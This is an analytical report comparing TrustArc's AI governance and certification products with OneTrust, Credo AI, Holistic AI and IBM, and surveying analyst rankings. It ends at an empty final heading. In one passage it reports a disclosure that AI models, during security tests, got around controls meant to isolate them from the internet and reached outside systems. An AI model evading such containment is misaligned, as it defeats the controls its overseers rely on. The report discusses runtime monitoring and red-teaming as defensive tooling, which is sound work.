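# TrustArc in the market for AI governance software

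## What does TrustArc sell for AI governance?

An AI governance platform is software that an organisation uses to list its AI systems, assess their risks, apply its policies to them and keep evidence of compliance. For example, a bank might have a customer chatbot from a supplier, its own credit-scoring model and a recruiting tool that its legal department doesn't know about. Each gets an entry in the platform's AI inventory, which records the system's owner and purpose, and later its risk assessments, approvals and supporting documents. In the November 2026 opinion piece *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, Houlihan similarly calls for a responsible owner for each use of AI, an assessment of its risks and evidence behind its approval.

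Companies buy AI governance software partly because of new rules. The *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP and the software vendor Credo AI, links the growth of AI governance programmes to laws and standards, as well as wider social and technical pressures. The EU AI Act sets a company's duties according to how risky a use of AI is and whether the company builds the system or only uses it. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and education. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, the duties for those uses were to start on 2 August 2026. According to TrustArc's *AI governance, from regulation to proof*, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus has moved that date to 2 December 2027, while transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026.

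Two other documents come up constantly in this market, and neither is a law. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary guidance that sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Much of it consists of questions an organisation should be able to answer. For example, in its playbook for the framework, NIST suggests asking what testing, if any, an organisation has done to find a system's errors and limitations. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it.

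Customers also often want proof before they sign. TrustArc's *Responsible AI Certification* argues that a third party's certificate reduces "procurement friction", the rounds of questions a supplier faces when it sells to a large business. This is a sales argument, but it fits the companies that have bought the certificate so far, most of which sell software or data to other companies.

### The company

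TrustArc began in 1997 as TRUSTe, a name it still uses for its seals. In October 2025 Bregal Sagemount, an investment firm that had backed TrustArc since 2019, sold it to Main Capital Partners, a private equity firm in The Hague, on undisclosed terms (Bregal Sagemount, 2025). The seller announced the deal on 20 October, but *Main Capital Partners acquires Trust Arc Inc*, a notice from the buyer's Canadian lawyers, Miller Thomson, gives 3 October as the date of the acquisition. Buyer and seller both say TrustArc has more than 1,200 customers in over 25 countries and more than 300 employees, but neither gives separate figures for AI governance. Main Capital Partners names Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Salesforce, Oracle, Samsung and Mattel among the customers, and plans further acquisitions to widen the product range. In a May 2026 press release, *Privacy Capability Struggles to Keep Pace With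 AI Adoption* (2026), TrustArc still used the label "an end-to-end privacy management platform".

### From the rule to the record

TrustArc presents its AI governance offerings as a sequence of steps. A customer uses Nymity Research to find out which rules apply, Assessment Manager to assess its systems, and PrivacyCentral to track fixes. If it wants outside proof, it can then apply for the TRUSTe Responsible AI Certification.

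Nymity Research is a legal database. Customers enter a question about a law, a country or a topic and get a summary with references to the underlying material. TrustArc (2025) said in December 2025 that the database held more than 50,000 references written by experts and that it was updated daily. A customer can look up what the EU AI Act requires of a recruiting tool, but needs its own records to know whether it has one.

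Those records are kept in a data inventory, which lists the customer's business processes, its systems and the outside companies it deals with. *AI Inherent Risk*, a TrustArc help article, explains how the software assesses risk from AI. The software automatically scores each record for inherent risk, the risk before accounting for safeguards, and staff can review the score. Depending on the risk level, the software then triggers a questionnaire. TrustArc supplies three ready-made questionnaires: an EU AI Risk Assessment, a general AI Risk Assessment and an AI Use Questionnaire. Once staff complete one, the software calculates a residual score for the risk that remains, and the customer can export the result as a PDF or spreadsheet for its auditors.

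The questionnaires are ordinary forms. TrustArc (2023) added its first AI template, with questions matched to the NIST framework, to a library of more than 66 existing assessments. TrustArc's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) pairs its questions with both the NIST framework and articles of the EU AI Act. The customer first enters the AI system's full name, then picks its own role: provider, deployer, distributor, importer or other. The role matters because the Act places heavier duties on the provider of a high-risk system than on a company that only uses one. A note beside the question warns that an importer or distributor may count as a provider if it changes the system's purpose or significantly modifies it.

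A score can only be as accurate as the answers it is based on, and an AI tool that nobody has entered in the inventory gets no score.

Customers use PrivacyCentral after an assessment has found something to fix. They choose the laws and standards they want to meet and supply evidence of what they already do. The module shows where the evidence falls short, tracks the remedial work and produces reports. In a review that TrustArc reproduces on its AI governance page, a customer from an IT services company credits PrivacyCentral with finding gaps "where we can better document policies, procedures, and notifications".

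The concrete features TrustArc offers are templates, scores, inventories and reports. As TrustArc describes these modules, none of them tests what an AI system produces or blocks the system while it runs. On an older page, *Is your AI governance program ready for global scrutiny?*, TrustArc promises "real-time visibility across all AI activities" but doesn't say there what the software would watch.

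For a time TrustArc also sold all this in fixed bundles, with compliance tracking as the basic offering and risk assessment as an extra. AI Starter included compliance tracking for five laws or standards and the related document templates. Starter customers could not assess their AI systems in the product, because the inventory, risk scores and risk assessments came only with AI Plus. AI Plus also included a Nymity Research licence, a public seal and a letter of attestation. AI Complete removed the limits on laws and licences. ISO standards cost extra in every bundle. TrustArc's current AI governance page no longer lists the bundles.

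### AI that does the compliance work

TrustArc also builds AI into its own product, separately from its tools for governing customers' AI. On 18 December 2025 it made Arc, a redesigned version of its platform, generally available. Arc includes an assistant called Ask Arc, which at launch mainly answered questions, such as how cookie rules differ between France and the UK, which of the customer's systems store customer identifiers, and what evidence the customer holds for a given requirement.

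By autumn 2026, Ask Arc could also carry out tasks. TrustArc's *Achieve Privacy Excellence with Agentic AI Privacy Compliance* gives an example in which a user types a sentence about a new support-ticket process and Ask Arc creates the record from it. Ask Arc can also add a supplier, launch a risk assessment of that supplier from an approved template, or generate a report for auditors. TrustArc has connected the platform to other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that links AI applications to outside data and tools. Ask Arc can use this connection to draw on the customer's own systems, and assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot can use it to consult the customer's TrustArc data.

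Arc can help with the inventory problem by recommending systems that the customer has not yet listed and prompting the customer to assign an owner. TrustArc's examples are common business programs (Okta, DocuSign and Box), not AI models, but a supplier's program may well contain AI.

A narrower tool, the AI Evidence Analyzer, assesses documents that a customer uploads as evidence. For example, it can judge whether a data protection officer's job description and employment contract show that somebody is accountable for privacy. According to TrustArc's *AI Evidence Analyzer FAQs*, the tool uses GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024 and that is far behind current models. The tool is off by default.

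TrustArc says that a person approves whatever Ask Arc creates or changes, but this is a useful check only if the person reads the draft. Hilary Wandall, chief ethics and compliance officer at the data company Dun & Bradstreet, says in a customer testimonial that work that used to take many hours now takes a few minutes. Faster record-keeping helps the compliance department, but it doesn't change how the customer's credit model or chatbot behaves.

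### The Responsible AI Certification

The last step of TrustArc's offer is the TRUSTe Responsible AI Certification, launched on 27 March 2024, which the company called the first AI certification with an explicit focus on data protection and privacy (TrustArc, 2024). It named four companies that were already interested: DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, which both measure online advertising, Dun & Bradstreet, and the sales-data company ZoomInfo. TrustArc issued the first certificate to DoubleVerify on 22 April (TrustArc, 2024). Integral Ad Science was also among the first holders, MediaNews4U reported, and Dun & Bradstreet followed in January 2025. The customer-data company Treasure Data, since renamed Treasure AI, joined them in August 2025 (Davis, 2025).

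It is hard to tell how many other companies hold the AI certificate. TrustArc cites "10,000+ certifications" when advertising it, but that number is for the TRUSTe seal in general, which also covers much older privacy programmes. In HRTech Cube's *iCIMS Certified for Responsible AI by TrustArc*, the recruiting-software company iCIMS described itself as "one of only a few companies ever" to obtain the AI certificate.

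The criteria fall under seven pillars. A certified company's AI should be valid and reliable; explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent; privacy-enhanced; fair, with the risk of harmful bias managed; safe; and secure and resilient. These are NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, almost word for word but in a different order. TrustArc says it also drew on the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the OECD's AI principles. Some of its short descriptions of the pillars include things an assessor could look for. Accountability includes a way for affected people to challenge a decision, and safety includes monitoring a system throughout its life. Other descriptions give an outcome, such as AI that performs "consistently and accurately over time", without a test or pass mark. Those would have to come from the detailed assessment criteria, which TrustArc links to in its *TRUSTe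 Data Privacy Certification Standards*.

TrustArc's seal certifies how a company manages its AI and is not a test result for any particular model. On its current page, TrustArc describes the certificate as proof that a customer's programme meets defined criteria, and says the assessment takes account of the customer's role. Certificate holders have described it in similar terms. DoubleVerify (2024) explained that TrustArc assesses the practices of organisations that develop and deploy AI, and Dun & Bradstreet announced that its "AI Governance Program" had met the criteria. TrustArc has been less careful elsewhere, inviting customers to "certify your AI systems".

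TrustArc's staff first guide an applicant through an assessment. The applicant then receives a gap analysis, a report on where it falls short of the criteria, with recommendations. TrustArc advises on how to fix the shortfalls and supplies document templates that the applicant can adapt. *Responsible AI Checklist* (2024), one of the templates TrustArc publishes, carries a warning that it may not cover every legal requirement. The platform keeps the assessment tasks and documents together as an audit trail. A successful applicant gets the seal to display in public and a letter of attestation to show to customers, partners or regulators. TrustArc then reviews the applicant annually and provides a service through which outsiders can bring privacy complaints.

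### What TRUSTe checks

TrustArc's *Assurance Program Governance Standards* (2023) sets out the rules for all this. The October 2023 text predates the AI certification by five months and does not list the AI programme. TrustArc now says the standards also bind Responsible AI clients. It can amend them at any time, so a later version may differ in detail.

Under the central provision, which is in the definitions, the client completes an assessment questionnaire about its practices, and TRUSTe "relies on the responses and evidence provided in the questionnaire" in making its decision. TrustArc also lets organisations define the certificate's scope "broadly or narrowly". To find out what a particular seal covers, one has to check its validation page, which TrustArc hosts and where it describes the scope in line with what the client has attested.

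TrustArc can go beyond the questionnaire. The client must, on reasonable request, hand over policies and procedures and open its websites to inspection, including members-only areas. TrustArc may monitor compliance periodically or audit the client on site "as warranted", at the client's expense, and it investigates complaints from the public. Between annual reviews, it commits to only one unprompted check, a random check of whether the web properties that carry the seal still follow the practices it reviewed. This check suits AI less well than privacy notices, which anybody can compare with what a website does, because a visit to a company's website reveals little about the accuracy of its credit model or the bias in its hiring tool.

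A client must get TrustArc's approval before making any change that weakens its privacy commitments, and must complete a review by each anniversary of its certification. It must correct any failing found in the review by that anniversary at the latest, or lose the certificate. TrustArc can also withdraw certification immediately, by giving notice, for a material breach such as misusing the seal, refusing to cooperate with an audit or engaging in deceptive trade practices.

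## How does TrustArc compare with OneTrust, Credo AI, Holistic AI and IBM?

TrustArc started in privacy compliance, and much of what it sells for AI governance is an older privacy tool with new questions added. Some competitors also started in privacy compliance, while others started with AI itself or with software for managing models in large businesses. These origins still explain much about what each product can do.

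### Where the vendors started

OneTrust is the closest match to TrustArc. When it joined an industry body for responsible AI, it said it had led the market in privacy management software for over five years (OneTrust, 2024). It announced its AI governance product in May 2023, in a release carried by Metro Atlanta CEO, *OneTrust Introduces AI Governance Solution to Inventory, Assess, and Monitor AI Risk* (2023). At first only selected customers could use the product, and LaCasse reported in *Trust intelligence vendor launches AI Governance solution* that OneTrust planned a general release for 2024.

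BigID also sells privacy management software. It specialises in finding personal data in a company's systems, and now assesses the risks of AI suppliers too. Truyo is harder to classify because, in a June 2026 press release, it calls itself an AI governance company and lists data privacy as one task among several, without mentioning a start in privacy (Truyo, 2026).

Credo AI has worked on AI governance since its founding in 2020, according to a company profile in AIwire (2021). The company says in *Measurable Trust for Every AI System* that its early product dealt with predictive models for tasks such as credit scoring and fraud detection. Everything Holistic AI advertises on its product page concerns AI. Its *Case Study* of the job marketplace Hired describes a bias audit of software that ranks candidates.

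IBM built watsonx.governance partly from its existing tools. For model evaluation, IBM refers customers to Watson OpenScale, which monitors models in use. IBM's *AI Governance* adds AI Factsheets, which record a model's training and test results, and OpenPages, a program for managing risk and compliance.

### How a privacy tool becomes an AI tool

Privacy laws require companies to know what personal data they hold, what they use it for and who receives it. Privacy software therefore records this in a data map, which TrustArc calls a data inventory. When a planned use of data looks risky, staff fill in a privacy impact assessment, a questionnaire about possible harm to the people concerned. Both tools can cover AI with few changes.

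TrustArc says customers can turn their data map into an AI inventory by marking the records where AI is in use "with a simple check mark". According to its help pages, the software then scores risk automatically from the answer about AI use and five other fields: the purposes of the processing, the types of data, the kinds of people the data describes, the number of those people and the volume of data. It rates a record with an AI-related purpose as high risk if there are at least two risk factors, medium if there is one and low if there are none. When the rating is high, it recommends the EU AI Risk Assessment for European locations. If the answer about AI use is "no", it recommends no AI assessment, however many risk factors there are.

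The five fields all come from privacy work. A hiring tool would probably score high, since it handles a lot of data about many people. A model that schedules maintenance for aircraft engines uses little personal data and would probably score low, although its mistakes could kill people. A reviewer who notices the problem can correct the score by hand.

TrustArc similarly adapts its privacy products for AI risk assessment. Its current AI page offers two general privacy products, Data Mapping & Risk Manager and Assessment Manager, with a ready-made AI template. One record can lead to both a privacy impact assessment and an AI assessment. TrustArc also extends supplier reviews to AI by calculating AI risk scores for outside companies as well as for the customer's own systems. In 2024, it added an AI counterpart to its TRUSTe privacy seal.

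OneTrust's 2023 product took a similar approach, but its product chief, Blake Brannon, told LaCasse that it also connected to the tools machine-learning engineers use, so it could detect when an engineer started a project or added training data. A compliance officer didn't have to wait for the engineer to fill in a form. The risk ratings still depended on forms, so a project could get a low rating for bias without anyone having measured it. In the OneTrust blog post *Embracing Responsible AI*, Habibbhai (2023) promised automatic risk levels for bias, fairness and transparency "based on respondent input".

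### The case for starting from privacy

Brannon favoured building on privacy software, arguing that AI is another use of the same data and that governing it is "still kind of a data governance problem". The privacy team often already knows which systems hold job applicants' data, who supplied those systems and who has to approve a change. TrustArc likewise calls a well-structured data inventory the foundation for AI transparency and risk management. Customers seem to have taken a similar view, as Habibbhai cites an IAPP figure that 50% of organisations were building AI governance on mature privacy programmes.

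This argument is sound for part of the work. Legal research carries over almost unchanged. TrustArc added the EU AI Act to PrivacyCentral in a batch of updates that also included Montana's privacy law and US telemarketing rules, and its legal chatbot can compare requirements across more than 1,000 laws, regulations and codes. Workflow carries over too, because chasing a supplier for documents or repeating a review after a change is much the same job in privacy and AI governance. Privacy staff are also the right people to ask when the risk is misuse of personal data.

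Brannon told LaCasse that most people would accept an algorithm that uses health data to predict cancer, but that using the same data to predict what somebody wants to eat, for advertising, would require consent. A privacy officer can deal with the question of consent, but a record of purposes and consents doesn't help establish whether the cancer prediction is correct.

OneTrust acknowledged some of the difficulty in its webinar *Building your AI inventory*, where its product staff offered ways to avoid "the pitfalls of repurposing records of processing" for AI. Credo AI says more bluntly that other vendors "retrofit GRC tools", meaning software for governance, risk and compliance, though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells an alternative. It also lists OneTrust among the programs its platform connects to, so a customer can use both.

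### Documenting, testing and controlling

Documenting an AI system means recording its purpose, who is responsible for it and what safeguards it should have. A company can do this thoroughly without knowing how often the system is wrong. Testing means running the system, or examining its past decisions, and measuring the results. Controlling it, which vendors call runtime enforcement, means stopping the system or changing what it does while it operates.

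Vendors with a privacy background make this distinction themselves. The OneTrust blog post *Why an AI Inventory Is the Foundation of AI Governance* (Koestenblatt, 2026) recommends moving from "attestation-based" governance, which relies on what people report, to "signal-based" governance, which relies on data from running systems. OneTrust's *Ship AI Faster With Risk Control Where AI Runs* says that policy documents and spreadsheet inventories "do not stop a model from leaking sensitive data".

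OneTrust's product has moved well beyond its 2023 version. In March 2026 the company announced real-time monitoring and enforcement for models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves (OneTrust, 2026). The current product can block an action, remove sensitive text or send a case to a person for review. Its features vary with where the customer's AI runs. For Amazon Bedrock, OneTrust lists usage figures, log analysis and detection of personal data. For Microsoft Foundry, it lists evaluation results and enforcement of guardrails, the rules that limit what a model may take in or produce. Developers can also build OneTrust's AI Guard into their own applications to catch sensitive data before it reaches a model. Much of this is still privacy work, now done on live systems. OneTrust can detect leaked personal data, such as a salary, but it relies largely on measurements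 from the connected platforms to assess the quality of a model's answers.

IBM gives the most detailed account of testing. *Evaluation metrics* lists ten measures of fairness, along with measures of accuracy and drift. Drift is a change over time in a model's input data or results, and it can make a model unreliable even if nobody has altered it. One of IBM's drift measures compares a model's estimated accuracy in use with its accuracy in training. For generative AI in live use, the fairness measures work only when the model sorts text into categories, so they don't cover a chatbot's free-form replies. IBM also advertises real-time guardrails and says it can govern models that run on other companies' platforms.

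Credo AI advertises drift detection and automated red-teaming, in which software attacks a system to find its weaknesses. It also checks agents' step-by-step logs for policy violations. Its *Agent Governor* checks each action before an agent takes it, then blocks it, allows it, passes it to a person or gives the agent further guidance. This tool is a research preview and so far works only with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Credo AI describes several other enforcement connections as "planned".

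Holistic AI says it assesses systems for bias, robustness, privacy and security before launch and monitors them afterwards. It is adding software agents that watch other AI systems, and agents "designed to intervene" when a system breaks a policy. That wording leaves unclear how much of this customers can use today.

Agents make the lack of control more serious, because they can act many times between reviews. In September 2026 Credo AI cited OpenAI's disclosure that, during security tests, its models had got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had reached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An annual questionnaire would have recorded that the controls existed, but not that the models had got around them.

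### The five products side by side

The vendors also differ on discovery, the search for unreported AI tools (often called "shadow AI"). Holistic AI's *Shadow AI Discovery* gives examples such as a language model imported into a code repository and a tool connected by a product team. Credo AI lists shadow AI discovery among its platform's features, although another of its pages invites customers to join a "private preview" of it. TrustArc also suggests missing systems, but to help privacy teams build an inventory of personal data, according to its *Data Mapping & Risk Manager*.

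TrustArc offers its own certification seal for a company's AI programme, and the other four vendors don't advertise one. Credo AI has instead added support for AIUC-1, an outside standard for AI agents, and presents this as a step towards independent audit.

IBM is the only one of the five with published prices. On its own cloud, it charges $0.60 per resource unit, and one model evaluation uses one unit. If a daily check counts as one evaluation, a year of checks on one model costs $219. On AWS Marketplace, *IBM watsonx.governance as a Service* costs $42,000 a year for five AI use cases, 25 simultaneous users and 12,000 evaluations, and each overage unit costs another $15,960. This version offers model evaluations only in Amazon's Mumbai region. The self-hosted version, listed on AWS Marketplace as *IBM watsonx.governance as a software*, costs $441,600 a year for a starting configuration.

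In the table, "unknown" means that the vendor's public product pages and documentation don't settle the matter. The vendor may still have the feature.

| | TrustArc | OneTrust | Credo AI | Holistic AI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Privacy teams | Governance, risk, data and security teams | Governance, legal, security and engineering staff | Governance teams in large companies | Data scientists, risk and compliance staff |
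| AI inventory and discovery | Data inventory with an AI check mark; suggests missing systems; detection of AI models unknown | Inventory; continuous discovery of models, agents and datasets | Registry; shadow AI discovery, possibly still in preview | Inventory; shadow AI discovery | Inventory; shadow AI detection |
| Risk assessment | Score from data fields, then questionnaires | Templates for laws and standards; automatic risk tiers | Risk library and ready-made policy packs | Assessment before launch, then monitoring | Risk categories and legal duties for each use case |
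| Model testing | Unknown | Shows results from connected platforms; own bias tests unknown | Red-teaming, drift and bias measures | Bias, robustness, privacy and security | Fairness, accuracy, drift and text quality |
| Runtime enforcement | Unknown | Yes, varies by platform | Research preview, Claude Code only | Announced; availability unclear | Real-time guardrails |
| Certification | TRUSTe Responsible AI seal | Unknown | Supports the AIUC-1 standard | Bias audits; own seal unknown | Unknown |
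| Published price | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | $0.60 per evaluation, or $42,000 a year for five use cases |

### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a retailer with offices in Paris and New York buys a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and recruiters look at the top of the list. The EU AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and requires them to publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

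In a questionnaire-based review, the retailer enters the tool in its inventory with an owner and a purpose, then answers questions about it. All five vendors document some version of this step. TrustArc's AI template runs to question 61, and most questions can be answered with yes, no or "not applicable". The questions include whether the retailer has obtained the supplier's instructions, including the tool's limits and risks, and whether human reviewers have the authority to override a decision. These are good questions to ask before signing a contract, because a buyer who has to answer "no" has something to fix.

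Another question is how much control people have over the system. A system that runs by itself scores 1 for the effectiveness of this safeguard, and one with a "human-in-command" scores 4. The retailer might well choose a high-scoring answer because a recruiter makes every job offer. But if the recruiter reads only the first 50 applications, the tool has in effect rejected all the other applicants.

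The template also has a question about whether mechanisms are in place to test and monitor the system for bias. "Yes" scores 4 and "no" scores 0, regardless of the test results. A follow-up question covers whether the company has dealt with the problems it found, so an honest respondent with bad results would lose points there. Neither question requires a number, and TrustArc describes the template as a self-assessment that "provides no guarantee".

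A bias test produces the number. If 600 men and 400 women apply and the tool shortlists 180 of the men and 84 of the women (invented figures), the selection rates are 30% and 21%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.7. *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics' public summary of an audit of a hiring assessment, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of potential bias. The ratio shows the retailer that something needs investigating, which four points for having a mechanism would not. It doesn't explain the gap or show whether the tool picks good employees.

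Three of the five vendors document this kind of test. IBM calls the measure "disparate impact". Holistic AI audited Hired for the New York law. Credo AI says data scientists at AdeptID, a customer, used its open-source tool Credo AI Lens to assess their models for the same law. The law calls for impact ratios and an analysis of combined groups, such as women of a particular ethnicity. OECD's *Credo AI Policy Packs* (2024) also lists Credo AI's work on this law for a human resources start-up. OneTrust can display evaluation results from platforms it connects to. It is unknown whether OneTrust or TrustArc can calculate an impact ratio for a hiring tool.

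Unlike AdeptID and Hired, which were testing their own technology, the retailer bought its technology from a supplier and may have no access to the model. It can ask the supplier for audit results, though these may come from other employers' applicants. It can also calculate selection rates from its own records if it knows its applicants' sex and ethnicity, but many employers don't have complete data on this.

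Monitoring repeats the measurement after the purchase. If the retailer starts hiring for warehouses as well as offices, the tool will receive a different mix of applications, and a previously acceptable ratio may become unacceptable. IBM documents drift measures for this, Credo AI advertises drift detection, and Holistic AI says it monitors systems in use. IBM's software can also look for indirect bias. For example, a model that isn't given applicants' ages may still use "student" as a sign of youth, and the software can search for such links if the customer supplies the ages.

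The last step is to act on a bad result. IBM documents "active debiasing", which corrects biased output while the model is running. OneTrust's blocking and redaction could keep personal data out of a prompt, but OneTrust doesn't describe using them to correct a biased ranking. If the supplier runs the tool on its own servers, the retailer may be unable to connect any of this software to it. The retailer can still stop using the ranking and have recruiters read the applications until the supplier fixes the tool.

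## What do analyst reports show about TrustArc's standing?

Companies often consult analyst reports, in which a research firm compares competing vendors, before buying this kind of software. TrustArc has done well in reports on privacy software, but its standing in AI governance is much less clear. TrustArc is not on the chart in Gartner's first ranking of AI governance platforms, and it is unknown whether several other reports cover the company.

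### A small market with many vendors

Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecasts that spending on AI governance will reach $492 million in 2026 and pass $1 billion by 2030. Trustible (2026), which sells AI governance software, cites another Gartner forecast that the market for these platforms will grow by 67.5% a year, from $65 million in 2024 to over $1.4 billion by 2030. At that rate, the market would be worth about $180 million in 2026, well under half of the $492 million in the first forecast. The two forecasts may count different kinds of spending, so neither is much use for estimating one vendor's share.

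Holistic AI quotes a 2026 Gartner report as saying that over 100 vendors market AI governance capabilities, though "few products meet the comprehensive needs" of the people who run AI governance in large companies. If 100 vendors shared the $492 million equally, each would get less than $5 million a year. Gartner expects the market to consolidate as buyers work out what they want. It also expects large companies to use an average of ten programs for governance, risk and compliance by 2028, up from eight in 2025, so a TrustArc customer might well buy a second product for AI.

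### Gartner's first ranking

On 16 June 2026 Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, a chart that rates 13 vendors on "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". TrustArc is not among them. OneTrust describes the chart on its website. The Leaders, which rate well on both measures, are IBM, ServiceNow and Truyo, and IBM rates highest on both. Holistic AI is the only Challenger, rated higher for execution than for vision. The Visionaries, rated higher for vision than for execution, are OneTrust, Airia, ModelOp, Credo AI and Monitaur. SAP, Relyance AI, Cranium AI and Saidot are Niche Players, in the lower half on both measures.

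TrustArc is the only one of the five vendors compared above that isn't on the chart. Its background in privacy can't be the whole reason, since OneTrust has the same background.

Monitaur says 13 vendors worldwide met Gartner's criteria for inclusion, but doesn't list the criteria. Gartner also gave some vendors an honourable mention, which in Trustible's case meant a short description of its product but no place on the chart. The full list of honourable mentions is unknown, and TrustArc could be on it.

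A companion report, *Critical Capabilities*, scores the products themselves on 13 capabilities and four typical uses. Holistic AI says it scored highest among the 13 vendors for AI risk and compliance, with 3.90 out of 5, and ranked in the top three for governing AI agents, with 3.81. A buyer who mainly needs help with compliance might therefore prefer Holistic AI to any of the three Leaders.

### Why Credo AI does better with Forrester than with Gartner

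In the third quarter of 2025, Forrester compared ten vendors in its Wave on AI governance and named Credo AI and IBM among the Leaders. Credo AI reports that it received the highest possible score in 12 criteria, including its catalogue of AI systems, policy management, testing workflows, vision and adoption. Less than a year later, Gartner placed Credo AI near the bottom of the Visionaries.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Both firms rate Credo AI's vision well, so they differ on execution. When Gartner rates execution, it usually considers a vendor's finances, sales and customer support as well as its product. In February, Gartner warned that innovative start-ups carry "risks related to acquisition and product continuity", and recommended platforms that enforce policies automatically while AI systems run. Credo AI is a fairly young company, and its tool for blocking agents'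 actions is still a research preview.

Size can't fully explain Credo AI's low rating for execution, though, because Truyo and Holistic AI are also far smaller than IBM and Gartner puts both above Credo AI on execution. Gartner and Forrester may also disagree about how widely customers use Credo AI's product. Forrester's analyst Michele Goetz wrote that Credo AI had "the highest adoption rate by large global enterprises", which is hard to reconcile with Gartner's low rating. Without Gartner's detailed scores for Credo AI, these explanations remain educated guesses.

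OneTrust's results show the opposite pattern. Forrester left it out of the same 2025 report because its solution wasn't complete enough and too few of Forrester's large clients had it in mind, according to Spotlight, a website that summarises analyst reports. ModelOp also missed out because it had too little market presence and clients didn't know it well enough, and Alation because it released its AI governance features after the cut-off date. By June 2026, both OneTrust and ModelOp were Visionaries on Gartner's chart.

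### Where TrustArc appears

IDC's December 2025 report on AI governance, *IDC MarketScape*, covers 20 vendors and is broader than Gartner's or Forrester's. To be included, a vendor needed at least 25 customers for its AI governance platform and had to operate in North America and one other region (Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy, 2025). The product had to have been on sale for at least a year and to cover conventional machine learning, generative AI and agents, although features planned for 2025 also counted. The Leaders include Microsoft, IBM, Databricks and Dataiku. It is unknown whether TrustArc is among the 20 vendors.

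It is unknown whether TrustArc is among the "representative vendors" named in Gartner's Market Guide of November 2025. Monitaur (2025), Credo AI and Airia (2025) all say they are. Forrester planned an overview of "responsible AI solutions" for the second quarter of 2026, and complained in its announcement that vendors' messages in this market were "difficult to decipher". It is also unknown whether that overview includes TrustArc.

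TrustArc appears in *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent*, which the research firm Frontier published on 9 November 2026. Frontier considered 46 vendors and product families, including TrustArc alongside compliance-software vendors such as Diligent and Drata. It compared 23 offers in more detail, but it is unknown whether TrustArc's was among them. Frontier says it is not ranking or certifying vendors, so inclusion isn't an endorsement. Its main argument is also unfavourable to products like TrustArc's, since it considers a register of AI systems an incomplete control if nothing enforces the rules.

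TrustArc's record in privacy software is stronger, although some of it is old. Forrester named TrustArc a Leader in its early 2020 report on privacy management software, which covered 15 vendors, and gave it the highest possible score in 12 criteria. QKS Group, a smaller research firm, included TrustArc in a 2025 comparison of privacy software alongside OneTrust, BigID and Relyance AI.

Forrester's newer privacy report, from the fourth quarter of 2025, would be more informative about TrustArc today because it also examines AI governance, but it is unknown whether the report covers TrustArc. OneTrust, a Leader in the report, says it got the highest possible score in seven of the eight AI-related criteria, which include AI risk assessment and enforcement of controls. BigID, also a Leader, says Forrester highlighted how it evaluates AI risks from outside companies. IDC's November 2025 report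 on privacy compliance software covered 16 vendors and also named OneTrust a Leader (OneTrust, 2025), but it is unknown whether TrustArc was one of the 16.

G2, an online software marketplace, ranks products with an algorithm that combines user reviews with public data on each vendor's market presence. TrustArc (2025) announced in February that it had come third on G2's Data Privacy list, "far ahead of any other privacy tech vendor". It presumably doesn't count the makers of the two higher-ranked products as privacy tech vendors. The ranking suggests that customers like TrustArc's privacy software, but it doesn't cover the AI risk templates or the Responsible AI seal.

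| Report | Subject | Vendors covered | TrustArc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner Magic Quadrant, June 2026 | AI governance | 13 | Not on the chart; honourable mention unknown |
| Gartner Market Guide, November 2025 | AI governance | Unknown | Unknown |
| Forrester Wave, Q3 2025 | AI governance | 10 | Unknown |
| IDC MarketScape, December 2025 | AI governance | 20 | Unknown |
| Frontier, November 2026 | AI governance | 46 considered, 23 compared | One of the 46; unknown whether one of the 23 |
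| Forrester Wave, Q1 2020 | Privacy software | 15 | Leader |
| QKS Group, Q2 2025 | Privacy software | At least 11 | Included; position unknown |
| IDC MarketScape, November 2025 | Privacy compliance | 16 | Unknown |
| Forrester Wave, Q4 2025 | Privacy software | Unknown | Unknown |
| G2 awards, February 2025 | Data privacy | Unknown | Third |

### What TrustArc's absence can mean

TrustArc's absence from Gartner's chart doesn't mean Gartner examined its product and found it poor. Microsoft, Databricks and Dataiku, all Leaders in IDC's report, aren't on the chart either. Truyo, one of Gartner's three Leaders, isn't among the 46 names Frontier lists.

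TrustArc may have too few AI governance customers to meet IDC's minimum of 25. It has more than 1,200 customers in total, but IDC counts only those that use the AI governance platform, and TrustArc doesn't publish that number.

TrustArc's product may also fall outside the analysts' definition. Gartner advises buyers to look for a central AI inventory, support for laws and standards, evidence for auditors and automatic enforcement of policies at runtime. TrustArc describes features for all of these except runtime enforcement, and in May 2026 it still called its product a privacy management platform. The definition may explain why Gartner gave Trustible an honourable mention but no place on the chart. Trustible's product also centres on an inventory, risk assessments and approvals, and its technology chief, Andrew Gamino-Cheong, says that governance "isn't about monitoring models in production".

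Or TrustArc may not have taken part. Analysts rely heavily on what vendors tell them, and a company that sells mainly to privacy teams may not think supplying that information is worth the effort. But declining doesn't always keep a vendor out of a report. For a 2025 report on data security, Forrester used public information, briefings and customer interviews to assess vendors that didn't fully participate, according to Spotlight.

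The definition seems the most likely reason because it fits TrustArc's description of its own product, but neither Gartner nor TrustArc has publicly confirmed this. Frontier treats missing public evidence about a product as "an uncertainty to resolve". A buyer could do the same by asking TrustArc whether it applied and which criteria it failed to meet.

### The limits of these reports

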